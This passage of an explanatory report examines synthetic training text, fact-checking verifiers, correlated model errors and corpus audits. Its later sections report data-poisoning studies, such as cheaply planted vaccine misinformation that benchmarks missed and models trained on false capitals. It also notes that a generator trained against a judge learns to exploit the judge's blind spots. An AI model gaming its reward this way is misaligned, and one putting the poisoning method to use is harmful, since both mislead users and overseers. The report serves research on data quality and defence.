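| Tables | Rephrased | 14.83 | 15.45 |
| Word problems | Rephrased | 15.31 | 14.50 |

Repeated runs of the same experiment varied by up to about half a point, so small gaps mean little. But the format of the rewriting clearly matters. Most of the older rephrasing prompts did no better than DCLM, the best web dataset, while all four FinePhrase formats beat it.

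The trivia column fits the worry about phi-4. The student trained on Cosmopedia scored far below even the one trained on poor web pages, which is expected if a generator writing from memory supplies few particular facts. The student trained on SYNTH also did badly, although SYNTH's seed articles were carefully chosen. That comparison may be unfair, because Pleias designed SYNTH for models that reason before answering, and these tests didn't let the student do so. Still, 50,000 seed articles, however good, cover much less of the world than the web does.

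A generator with one billion parameters did slightly better on word problems than one with 27 billion, and the sizes in between brought no gain either. A generator with 270 million parameters was too small, and its student averaged 13.80. The pattern was much the same for students of up to 6.2 billion parameters. But one complicated prompt, which has the generator plan its rewrite as an expert would, worked better with a generator of four billion.

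The one-billion-parameter generator's average lead over the 27-billion-parameter one comes entirely from SQuAD, a reading test, where the smaller generator's student scored 53.8 and the larger one's scored 42.1. On the other eleven benchmarks taken together, the larger generator's student was slightly ahead. On school mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, scores rose with every increase in generator size, from 10.6 to 14.3. So generators above one billion parameters didn't raise the average score, but that doesn't show that the generator's accuracy never matters.

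Rewriting also makes poor pages usable. A student trained half on tutorials made from FineWeb-LQ and half on FineWeb-HQ averaged 12.99, compared with 11.82 for FineWeb-HQ alone. Developers therefore have a reason to rewrite pages they would otherwise discard. These pages scored low for educational value, which is different from accuracy, but they are probably less accurate than the pages developers would have kept.

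### How much of it should a student read?

Kang and colleagues studied mixtures of real and synthetic text on a larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to three billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted unseen text from 14 subject areas and Wikipedia. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, training on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same level of prediction five to ten times faster than training on web text alone.

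Textbook-style text on its own gave clearly worse results than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbook-style text also did worse. A mixture with one-third overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, although the advantage seemed to shrink as the models got bigger. Kang and colleagues saw in these results some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict, even after a single generation of training on model output, but they saw none with rephrased text.

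Kang and colleagues found that roughly 30% was a good share for rephrased text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60 to 80% synthetic text. The results probably differ because the groups measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict mostly human writing, which models learn best from human writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions, so training on a corpus full of questions and answers helps. They warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the test. Both groups agree that some real text should stay in. Without it, the model trained on tutorials scored 12.32 instead of 14.30, with by far the largest drop on the SQuAD reading test.

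Neither of these measurements checks whether the training text is true.

### How many errors does the generator add?

Yang and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from their real corpus and 10,000 from each of two generators, then used an automated fact-checker to look for statements that contradict established knowledge. Both generators had three billion parameters, but one was trained on 10 billion tokens of real text and the other on 50 billion.

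| Documents | Factual error | No error | No verdict possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 1.81% | 66.74% | 31.44% |
| Generator with 50 billion tokens | 8.65% | 59.43% | 31.91% |
| Generator with 10 billion tokens | 15.09% | 50.47% | 34.43% |

About a third of the documents got no verdict, for instance because they told a personal story that nobody could check. Among the rest, errors appeared in 2.6% of real documents, 12.7% of those from the better generator and 23% of those from the weaker one. More real data nearly halved the error rate, but even the better generator's rate was almost five times that of real web text.

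The figure for real text, fewer than 2% of web pages with a mistake, is suspiciously low. Human checkers confirmed contradictions for 3.3% of individual facts in Wikipedia (see the first section), and a web page usually contains many facts. The checker probably caught mainly glaring errors, such as people who never existed, and missed wrong dates. If so, all three figures are too low, and the gap between real and synthetic text could be smaller than it looks, because small generators make a lot of glaring errors. The method also counts documents rather than mistakes, so a page with ten mistakes counts the same as a page with one.

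The effect on a student model depends on how much of its training text is synthetic. In the smaller experiment, the synthetic share was 37.5%. If real and synthetic documents are about equally long, the proportion of faulty documents in the training text rises from 1.8% to about 6.8%. In the larger experiment, only 12.5% of the text was synthetic, and the proportion rises to about 2.7%.

The students did better despite the added errors. In the smaller experiment, their average accuracy on question-answering benchmarks was 50.0%, compared with 47.7% when the same computing power was spent on repeating the real documents. That gain is about 42% of what a student got from 20 times as much real text. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 25.9%. The benefit of fresh material apparently outweighed the harm from the errors, at least for the facts that benchmarks test.

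A generator that stays close to its source makes fewer mistakes. Yang and his co-workers labelled 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph corpus by hand and judged 53% of them subjective. The source document supported 94.4% of the rest, with an uncertainty range of 89% to 99%, because only about 70 sentences remained and roughly four were unsupported. The generator was also strong and the documents were easy. Yang expects more hallucination with harder sources, such as difficult research papers. Many of the sources were stories, so the figure measures faithfulness to the source rather than truth about the world.

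### Can training make a generator faithful?

Faithfulness depends heavily on the generator, which can be trained for it. Yu and Xiong (2026) did this with a system called SynPro, described in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Their generator, which has about one billion parameters, either rephrases a document or reformats it, for example as a question with an answer. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and gets a numerical reward for each. The reward was based on the quality of the writing, its faithfulness to the source, and how useful the text would be to the student model at its current stage of training.

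To test the result, they had three versions of the generator reformat 1,000 documents that had not been used in this training. A second model, the judge, compared each output with its source. An output counted as faithful if the question was on topic and the source supported the answer.

| Generator | Faithful outputs |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% |
| Trained for quality, without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% |
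| Trained with the faithfulness reward | 96.1% |

The untrained generator gave a wrong or unsupported answer 57% of the time, and most of its other failures were off-topic questions. In rephrasing, training the generator to write well without also rewarding faithfulness moved its rewrites further from the original meaning. A standard measure of similarity in meaning between the original and the rewrite fell from 0.68 to 0.52, while the fully trained version reached 0.75.

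The 96.1% figure needs some care because the judge that measured it also supplied the reward. A generator trained against a judge learns to satisfy it, including by exploiting the errors it misses. Yu and Xiong made the judge by training a small model on 10,000 verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast Google model. The judge was right on 95% of test cases, which isn't accurate enough to distinguish a generator that is 96% faithful from one that is 92% or 99% faithful.

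Yu and Xiong also checked the outputs without the judge, by comparing the names in each one with those in the source. By this measure, 76% of the trained generator's outputs did well, against 62% of the untrained one's. The improvement is real but much smaller than the one in the judge's scores. Neither number quite measures accuracy, because an output can have all the right names and still get the facts wrong, for example by saying that Tenzing reached the summit an hour before Hillary.

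Even a perfect judge of this kind would approve "Hillary was from Australia", since the page says so.

### Better scores from worse text

SynPro also shows that benchmark scores can improve even when synthetic text is unfaithful to its sources. In Yu and Xiong's smallest experiments, a student model with 400 million parameters averaged 46.8% on nine benchmarks after training repeatedly on real documents. Adding text from the untrained generator, whose reformatted documents were mostly unfaithful, raised the average to 48.5%. The full system raised it to 50.3%, and removing only the faithfulness reward brought it back to 48.5%. So faithfulness helped, but the unfaithful text also raised scores, and a developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that it was good data.

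For FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues compared word problems written by SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, two generators of the same size. SmolLM2's equations were correct 57.3% of the time, against 78.9% for Qwen 3, and nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's word problems contained no numbers. Yet across the four FinePhrase formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55, while those trained on Qwen 3's averaged 14.49.

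Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to variety. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, Qwen 3 began 7,619 with the same few characters and used only 40 different openings, whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897. There could also be other explanations, since SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting, and much of its lead again came from the SQuAD reading test. The students were also so small that they could barely do arithmetic, whichever generator produced their training text. A larger student might learn the wrong sums well enough for the tests to reveal it. Still, the comparison shows that a company can't establish that its corpus is accurate by pointing to the scores of a model trained on it.

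### Why rewriting adds no evidence

Suppose a generator rewrites the travel page a thousand times. The student now has a thousand more documents in which Hillary is Australian, but there is no more reason to believe it than before. If the generator works only from the page, it will write the same things whether or not the page is right. In symbols, let H be the claim about Hillary, D the page and R the rewrite. Then

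P(R | D, H true) = P(R | D, H false),

and it follows that P(H | D, R) = P(H | D). The rewrites are like the four people in the previous section who copied a fifth, and they multiply the odds by 1. Ordinary pretraining makes no allowance for this. A student learns from how often a claim appears, so it may well become more confident without any better grounds.

Yang uses a simplified mathematical model to explain how rewriting can teach a student anything. In the model, documents state relations between pairs of things, and a student learns only the relations stated in the documents it trains on. For example, one document might state that Tenzing climbed Everest with Hillary, and another that John Hunt led Tenzing's expedition. Neither document connects Hunt with Hillary, so a student trained on both doesn't learn that relation. A generator finds the chain that joins them and writes out the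 conclusion, that Hunt led the expedition Hillary was on, and the student can then learn it directly.

After t rounds of this, the share of all possible pairs that the student knows is roughly

p + C × (1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> μ(k)(1 − a<sub>k</sub>)<sup>t</sup>).

Here p is the share that the original documents stated outright, and C depends on how many more pairs they connect through some chain. μ(k) is the proportion of chains that are of type k, and a<sub>k</sub> is how quickly the generator reaches them. As t grows, the terms (1 − a<sub>k</sub>)<sup>t</sup> shrink towards zero and the share levels off at p + C, a ceiling set by the original documents. In this model, the generator writes nothing about a pair that no chain joins, however many rounds it runs.

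The formula matched the improvement that Yang measured up to 455 million synthetic tokens. But it assumes that the generator makes no errors and that the source relations are correct. If one document contains the false claim that Hillary was Australian, chains of relations that include this claim can lead to further falsehoods, such as that one of the first two people to climb Everest was Australian.

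In practice a generator also uses what it learned in training, so it may well correct the sentence to say that Hillary was a New Zealander. The correction adds evidence that the page lacked, but only from the generator's own training text. Such corrections work best for famous people, whom the student's training text probably already covers well. For an obscure person who appears on two web pages, what the generator learned may be less accurate than either page.

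A generator needs outside help to learn more than the page and its own memory contain. It can retrieve other documents, such as a biography that records Hillary's birth in Auckland, which help to the extent that their authors didn't rely on the same mistaken source. It can compute, which adds no observations but can settle whether a conclusion follows. A simple calculator would have caught many of SmolLM2's wrong equations. Somebody can also take measurements, as the surveyors did on Everest. Measurement is the most direct way to learn something new about the world, but nobody can time the first ascent again. For claims like that, a developer has to find other accounts and decide which to believe.

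## How could the truth of trillions of words be checked?

Historians routinely find other accounts of an event and decide which to believe, but a training corpus contains far too many claims for people to check this way. A reasonable guess is that a trillion tokens of text hold 40 billion checkable claims. If a person settled one every ten minutes, checking them all would take more than three million working years. So the verifier, meaning whatever accepts or rejects each piece of text, would nearly always have to be a program.

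### How an automatic fact-checker works

Most such programs descend from two systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, credit FActScore with being the first to check long texts by breaking them into small claims. SAFE added web searches. Later systems mostly keep the same steps:

1. Split the text into claims that each say one thing.
2. Set aside whatever nobody could check, such as opinions and instructions.
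3. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
4. Have a model decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

Researchers built these systems to grade chatbots' answers. A developer cleaning a corpus needs to add a fifth step, fixing or removing the claims that fail.

Splitting sentences into separate claims can lose context. A careless splitter turns "Some historians think George Mallory reached the summit of Everest in 1924" into "George Mallory reached the summit of Everest in 1924", a claim the writer never made. Wang and colleagues avoid this by checking whole sentences and breaking up only the complicated ones. On chatbot answers averaging 465 words, their system checked about 17 sentences per answer, while SAFE checked 94 separate claims.

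It isn't clear how much splitting helps. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model split claims before ten different checkers judged them, and no checker's average score moved by more than about half a point. But *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) found that reading a long summary one sentence at a time exposed single wrong details that reading it whole had missed.

The search step has trouble with people who share a name. George Mallory's grandson, also called George Mallory, did reach the summit of Everest, in 1995. A search on the elder Mallory could find an accurate page about the grandson and count it as support for a claim that the elder reached the summit. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives its human annotators the rule that evidence about a namesake neither supports nor contradicts a claim. An automatic checker needs the same rule and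 must also be able to tell the two people apart.

Checking also depends on the quality of the sources. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) allowed evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, mainly those of governments, universities, newspapers and established companies. Even so, its annotators relied on only 6.7% of the pages the searches returned. Such a list keeps out many poor sources, but it doesn't prevent circular support. Ten newspapers may have copied one agency report, or a page may repeat what a model wrote from the text being checked.

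One search per sentence is rarely enough. Wang and colleagues gave a checker built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten search results per sentence, and it caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. With twenty results it caught 11%, apparently because the extra material was mostly noise. Running new searches on just the doubtful parts raised the share caught to 52%.

Many claims can't be confirmed or refuted. Niwa and colleagues took 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Professional annotators judged that 9.1% could not be evaluated at all and that the evidence was inconclusive for another 29.2%. All but two of the claims had pages to consult, so a lack of search results was rarely the cause. At these rates, keeping such claims would leave more than a third of the text unverified, but removing them would probably discard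 a lot of true but obscure information.

The judging model can also make mistakes when it has good evidence. The answers to 46% of the questions in that study could change over time, so a verdict is of little use without a date. When Niwa and colleagues showed the models the full chatbot answer around each claim, the share of claims that one open model judged supported rose from 54% to 93%, although they had told it to judge only the claim. The two commercial models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much less affected.

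Correcting a claim means generating text, which can introduce new errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 test by the company Vectara in which the latest models from four leading developers summarised documents they were given. Their hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Any corrected passage would therefore have to go back through the checker.

### How accurate are the best checkers?

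The usual test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with 29,320 test claims. Each claim comes with a document and a human label recording whether the document supports it. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5%. One of them is GauntletScore, sold by Hobbs and Hinson's company, which questions up to three commercial models about each claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The margin of error is about a point either way, so the top few systems are effectively tied. The separate rates tell a buyer more than the average does:

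| Checker | Evidence | Supported text kept | Unsupported text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Supplied | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| One of its models alone | Supplied | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini | Web search | 86.5% | 56.1% |
| ElementCheck with GPT-5.1 | Web search | 67.0% | 79.8% |

A single accuracy score can hide how many unsupported claims a model passes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, with Jev, a much cheaper "decision model" that returns a choice and a probability but writes no text. On 495 claims, their balanced accuracy differed by less than a point. But Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1%, a large difference if the purpose is to keep falsehoods out.

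Results also depend on the material. On ExpertQA, a dataset of specialist questions and answers, every leading system scores around 60%, not far above guessing. Summaries of full-length news articles are a lot like rephrased web pages. GauntletScore had the best result on the leaderboard for these summaries, but it caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims.

Some of the shortfall comes from flaws in the test. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark, because earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. On the cleaned set, their eight-billion-parameter model, FaithLens, scored 86.4 out of 100 on a related measure, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. So a small specialised checker can match a large general model, at least at comparing a claim with a document.

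Comparisons with human judgment give similar figures. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of a model-written encyclopedia, reports that human experts agreed with its automatic judge on 88% to 94% of the claims the judge had called supported or undecidable. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several models agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed least often and tended to be lenient, which is a concern because xAI's encyclopedia labels its articles "fact-checked by Grok".

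Nearly all these numbers measure faithfulness, not factual accuracy. Checking whether a claim is true also requires finding the right source, and models score lower when they have to do that. The six models that Niwa and colleagues tested scored between 0.69 and 0.77 out of 1 when given the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it in excerpts of up to ten pages.

### Claims that a computer can settle

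Some claims have much better checks than a model's opinion. A person or a model can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program then checks every step. A proof that passes is correct unless the checking program has a bug. The weak point is the translation from English, because someone has to make sure that the formal statement means the same thing.

Code is fairly easy to check. If a tutorial prints a program and its output, a developer can run the program and compare the results. This shows what the program does with that input, though it may still fail on others. Software can also redo sums, percentages and unit conversions, look up a reference in a library catalogue, or compare a stated temperature with a weather station's records.

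Rule-based checks are fast. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a rule-based program that compares the claims in a generated explanation with the structured data behind it. It ran about 88,000 verifications a second on one processor core, so 40 billion would take about five days. For academic citations, *HALLMARK* (2026) found that asking a language model cost roughly 100 times as much as using rule-based tools.

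Simple rules do badly on loose prose, however. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the full test, it caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. A rule like this could reject "about 29,000 feet" as the height of a 29,032-foot mountain because the numbers don't match, even though the description is fair.

The bigger limitation is that computation can check little of what most writing says. In the earlier Everest paragraph, arithmetic settles one of the seven claims and a survey record settles another, and few web pages contain as many numbers. At a generous guess, such checks might cover a few per cent of the claims in ordinary web text, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and finance. LawZero expects to find its verified facts in much the same fields. A developer could make those parts of a corpus very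 accurate without improving the history or biography at all.

### How many false claims would get through?

The following example uses assumed numbers. A corpus of one trillion tokens contains 40 billion claims, and 5% of them, or 2 billion, are false. The verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones.

It then removes 1.6 billion false claims and 1.9 billion true ones. What remains is 400 million false claims and 36.1 billion true ones, so the residual error rate, the share of claims still false after checking, is 0.4/36.5, or about 1.1%. In general, if f is the share of claims that are false at the start, c the share of those that the verifier catches and w the share of true claims it wrongly rejects,

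residual error rate = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w)].

Each row of the table uses different inputs. The last two use the measured rates of GauntletScore and of ElementCheck with GPT-5.1, with "unsupported" counted as "false". This is only roughly right, because many unsupported claims are true.

| False at start | False claims caught | True claims rejected | False removed | True removed | Residual error rate |
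|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 1.6 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.1% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 0.3 billion | 2.0 billion | 0.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 5.0% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 1.9 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.3% |
| 5% | 77.2% | 18.1% | 1.5 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.4% |
| 5% | 79.8% | 33.0% | 1.6 billion | 12.5 billion | 1.6% |

A verifier would have to catch about 98% of false claims to bring the residual rate from its starting point down to 0.1%, and the checkers above all catch far fewer.

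The fewer false claims a corpus contains to begin with, the more true claims the verifier throws out for each false one it removes. If only 1% of claims are false, that ratio is about six to one. GauntletScore kept 95% of the supported claims in news summaries but 60.5% of those in ExpertQA, so a developer who used it this way would lose a far larger share of specialist knowledge than of news.

Correcting the rejected claims can leave a higher share of false claims in the corpus than deleting them, because more than half of the 3.5 billion rejected claims in the first row are true. Suppose a generator repairs every false claim but makes one in ten of the true ones false. It creates 190 million new false claims. Together with the 400 million that the verifier missed, they make up about 1.5% of the corpus, which is more than deletion would leave.

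The number of claims to check is uncertain. ElementCheck found 17 sentences per answer, which would mean about 28 billion checks per trillion tokens, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. SAFE's 94 claims per answer would mean about 150 billion.

### What would it cost?

Published prices for checking claims vary widely. The researchers do Rosario and Atef give a cost per thousand claims for both of their models when the evidence is supplied. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of how hard it is to check machine-written misinformation, priced web searches at 2.5 cents each. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professionals to check it from scratch.

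| Method | Published price | 40 billion claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.048 per 1,000 claims | $1.9 million |
| FaithLens | About $0.08 per 1,000 claims | $3.3 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 per 1,000 claims | $357 million |
| One web search per claim | $0.025 per search | $1 billion |
| Professional annotators | $7.50 per claim | $300 billion |

For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the totals would be 15 times larger. The cheap models look affordable even then, although the verifier would have to process far more text than the corpus contains. Jev averaged 1,139 input tokens per claim, so checking one trillion tokens would mean processing about 46 trillion.

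Searching accounts for most of the cost of checking. It made up about two-thirds of the cost in *VEX-Bench*, where some articles that cost a tenth of a cent to write cost more than 20 cents to verify. A developer with its own copy of the web would presumably build its own search index and pay much less than the retail price. It could also check a claim just once, even if the claim appears on ten thousand pages. So cost probably doesn't rule the project out. A company that trains leading models could pay for a first pass, but no verifier currently available to it catches 98% of false claims.

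### Would a second model catch what the first one missed?

One remedy is to run a second verifier and keep only the claims that both accept. If each catches 80% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 80% of what the first missed, leaving 4% of the false claims. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 20% remain, the same as with one verifier.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the two verifiers accept shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of the false claims, the share that both accept is

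p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)],

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. Here is what it gives for the assumed corpus, if wrongful rejections are correlated to the same degree:

| Correlation | False claims both accept | Number left | Residual error rate |
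|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80 million | 0.2% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 163 million | 0.5% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 195 million | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 400 million | 1.1% |

The middle rows use measured values. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. In one set of tests, which read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those levels, a second pass is useful because it roughly halves the errors, but an independent check would cut them fivefold. Choosing a model from another family helped only slightly. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, because each model's own error rate mattered about as much as the overlap.

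Stronger models may share more of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong agreed on the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

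A larger panel doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Statisticians convert k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time.

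Agreement between models is still informative in some fields. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that it can be a better check on reasoning than models trained for that purpose. Its panel of models was unanimously wrong on 3% of 198 science problems, or 2% after excluding two doubtful cases. Each of the remaining errors came from a convention or assumption that all the models shared, and voting can't reveal such errors.

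Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It gives two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made an error together. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

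New evidence seems to correct more errors than another opinion does. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight model answers all agreed. On three standard tests, 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved documents that argued against the answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Most of the wrong answers survived even this, but the result suggests that a second pass should search different sources, not just use a different model. The errors that remain after several verifiers are the ones all the models make, and a later model trained on them may be used as the next verifier.

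### Auditing a random sample

People can estimate how accurate the corpus is by carefully checking a random sample of the finished text. If a share p of all claims is false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no false one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if checkers find no errors in about 3,000 claims, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If they found one error, they would need a sample of about 4,700 claims to reach the same conclusion. The corpus in the worked example would fail this test, since a sample of 3,000 would contain about 33 false claims.

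At $7.50 a claim, the sample costs $22,500, which is trivial compared with the cost of building the corpus. But the checkers have to be far more accurate than people usually are. In a re-check of 50 claims by Niwa and colleagues, two new annotators both agreed with the original label on 94% of the claims, even though they had the deciding passage in front of them. Disagreement at that rate would affect 180 claims in a sample of 3,000, while an error rate of 0.1% means only three false ones. Careful auditors would have to settle each disputed case. If they recognised only half of the false claims, finding none in the sample would support an error rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%.

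If auditors can't decide 38% of the sampled claims, as in that study, they need to draw nearly 4,900 claims to get 3,000 verdicts. Even then, the result applies only to claims that people can check, and the rest may well be false more often.

An auditor also learns very little about rare topics from a single overall sample. Suppose 1% of the claims concern obscure people and places, 5% of those are false, and every other claim is true. The sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of the obscure claims, and there is a 21% chance that all 30 would be true. The overall error rate is below 0.1% in this case, but a student model asked about a minor Sherpa climber would draw on text in which one claim in 20 is wrong. An auditor who wants the same assurance for each obscure subject needs to check 3,000 claims about each one. For 20 subject areas, that makes 60,000 claims, or $450,000 at the same price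 per claim.

### What a public audit would have to disclose

Hobbs and Hinson's test of GauntletScore is worth copying in some respects. They froze the system before the test, committed to stopping rules in advance, ran every claim once and published all 29,320 verdicts with the scoring program. But they kept the prompts, the rules and the names of the underlying models secret, so outsiders can confirm the score but can't repeat the test. AI agents read the sampled errors they discuss, and no human checked those readings.

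An audit of a truth-seeking corpus would need to publish at least the following:

- the exact version of the corpus and the method of drawing the sample, including whether text that the student sees five times counted five times;
- the rules for splitting text into claims, the date at which each claim had to be true, and how many claims the auditors set aside or couldn't decide;
- every sampled claim with its surrounding text, verdict and evidence, so that a sceptic can look for mistakes;
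- which sources counted as evidence, and what the auditors did to exclude pages copied from each other or written by a model;
- the verifier's two error rates, for false claims passed and true claims rejected, broken down by subject;
- what the developer deleted or rewrote, with a sample of the original passages, because a sample of the finished corpus can't reveal true claims that are no longer there;
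- who the human checkers were, how often they disagreed before discussing a case, and who paid them.

The developer should not choose the sample, because if it knew which 3,000 claims the auditors would examine, it could correct only those and ignore the other 40 billion.

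## Does a more accurate corpus give a more accurate model?

A good audit would show that a corpus is accurate, but training on it may not give developers the accurate model they want. In experiments described earlier, students scored higher after training partly on generated text that contained more mistakes than real web pages. A student can also train on only true statements and still make things up.

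### How much harm does false text do?

In the best-known experiment, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University planted machine-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a public training corpus. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. When false claims about vaccines made up 0.01% of the training text, more than 10% of the trained models' answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report. At 0.001%, more than 7% of the answers were still harmful.

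Poisoning 0.001% of a corpus of 2 trillion tokens would take 20 million tokens. Alber and colleagues estimated that 40,000 articles would be enough, and that generating them would cost under $100. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, widely used benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

The worked example in the previous section left 1.1% of claims false, roughly a thousand times this dose. The two are not fully comparable, because the planted text was all about one subject and all misleading in the same direction, while the errors a verifier misses could be about anything. But a student model learns about vaccines mainly from text about vaccines, so a dose that is negligible for the corpus can be large for the topic, and a low overall error rate is not much reassurance.

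It also matters whether the errors are consistent with each other. Karpathy guessed that the web's mistakes cancel out at a large enough scale. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a similar idea by training models from scratch on mathematical problems with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. The wrong answers were random slips in one kind of corpus and all followed a single false rule in another. The score is the share of probability the model gives to the right answer, with every possible wrong answer counted against it. A model that only copied the proportions in its training text would score 50%.

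| Wrong answers in the training text | 418 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Half, random slips | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Half, one consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |

So training partly averages out random errors but not consistent ones, although the models did slightly favour the truth over one consistent rule of a different design, for reasons that remain unclear. When consistent errors outnumbered correct answers, the models favoured the errors. In a smaller experiment, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

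The top row is about the best available evidence for cleaning a corpus, because its scores are for problems that the models had not seen in training. The result may not extend to facts such as birth dates, since a student model can solve new arithmetic problems by applying rules it has learned, but can't work out when a stranger was born that way. The experiment also suggests that developers should worry most about mistakes that many sources share, which a panel of similar verifiers is most likely to miss.

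### Can new text change what a model already believes?

Musk proposed retraining Grok on corrected text. If the retraining starts from an existing model, the new text has to override what the model already learned. Synthetic documents can do this, at least on the surface. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued the training of eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained twin models on the same text with the true capitals. In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models trained on false capitals favoured the false one in 95.8% to 100% of tests.

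They then used the models in a guessing game. A program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The false training made the program pick the planted capital more often, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Total accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because the program also picked more cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one.

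Further training on true statements may not repair a model that has learned false ones. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true capitals with false ones, then trained the misled models further on the true ones. The models again favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had the same corrective training but had never trained on the false statements reached 88.4%. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, most of the ability survived. These results come from three runs of one model, so they may not hold widely. They suggest that training on clean text from the start is better than correcting a model later, and that direct questions can fail to detect the remaining damage.

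Tian and Rizoiu also ran a small test of the effect of correcting real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a model on these posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text.

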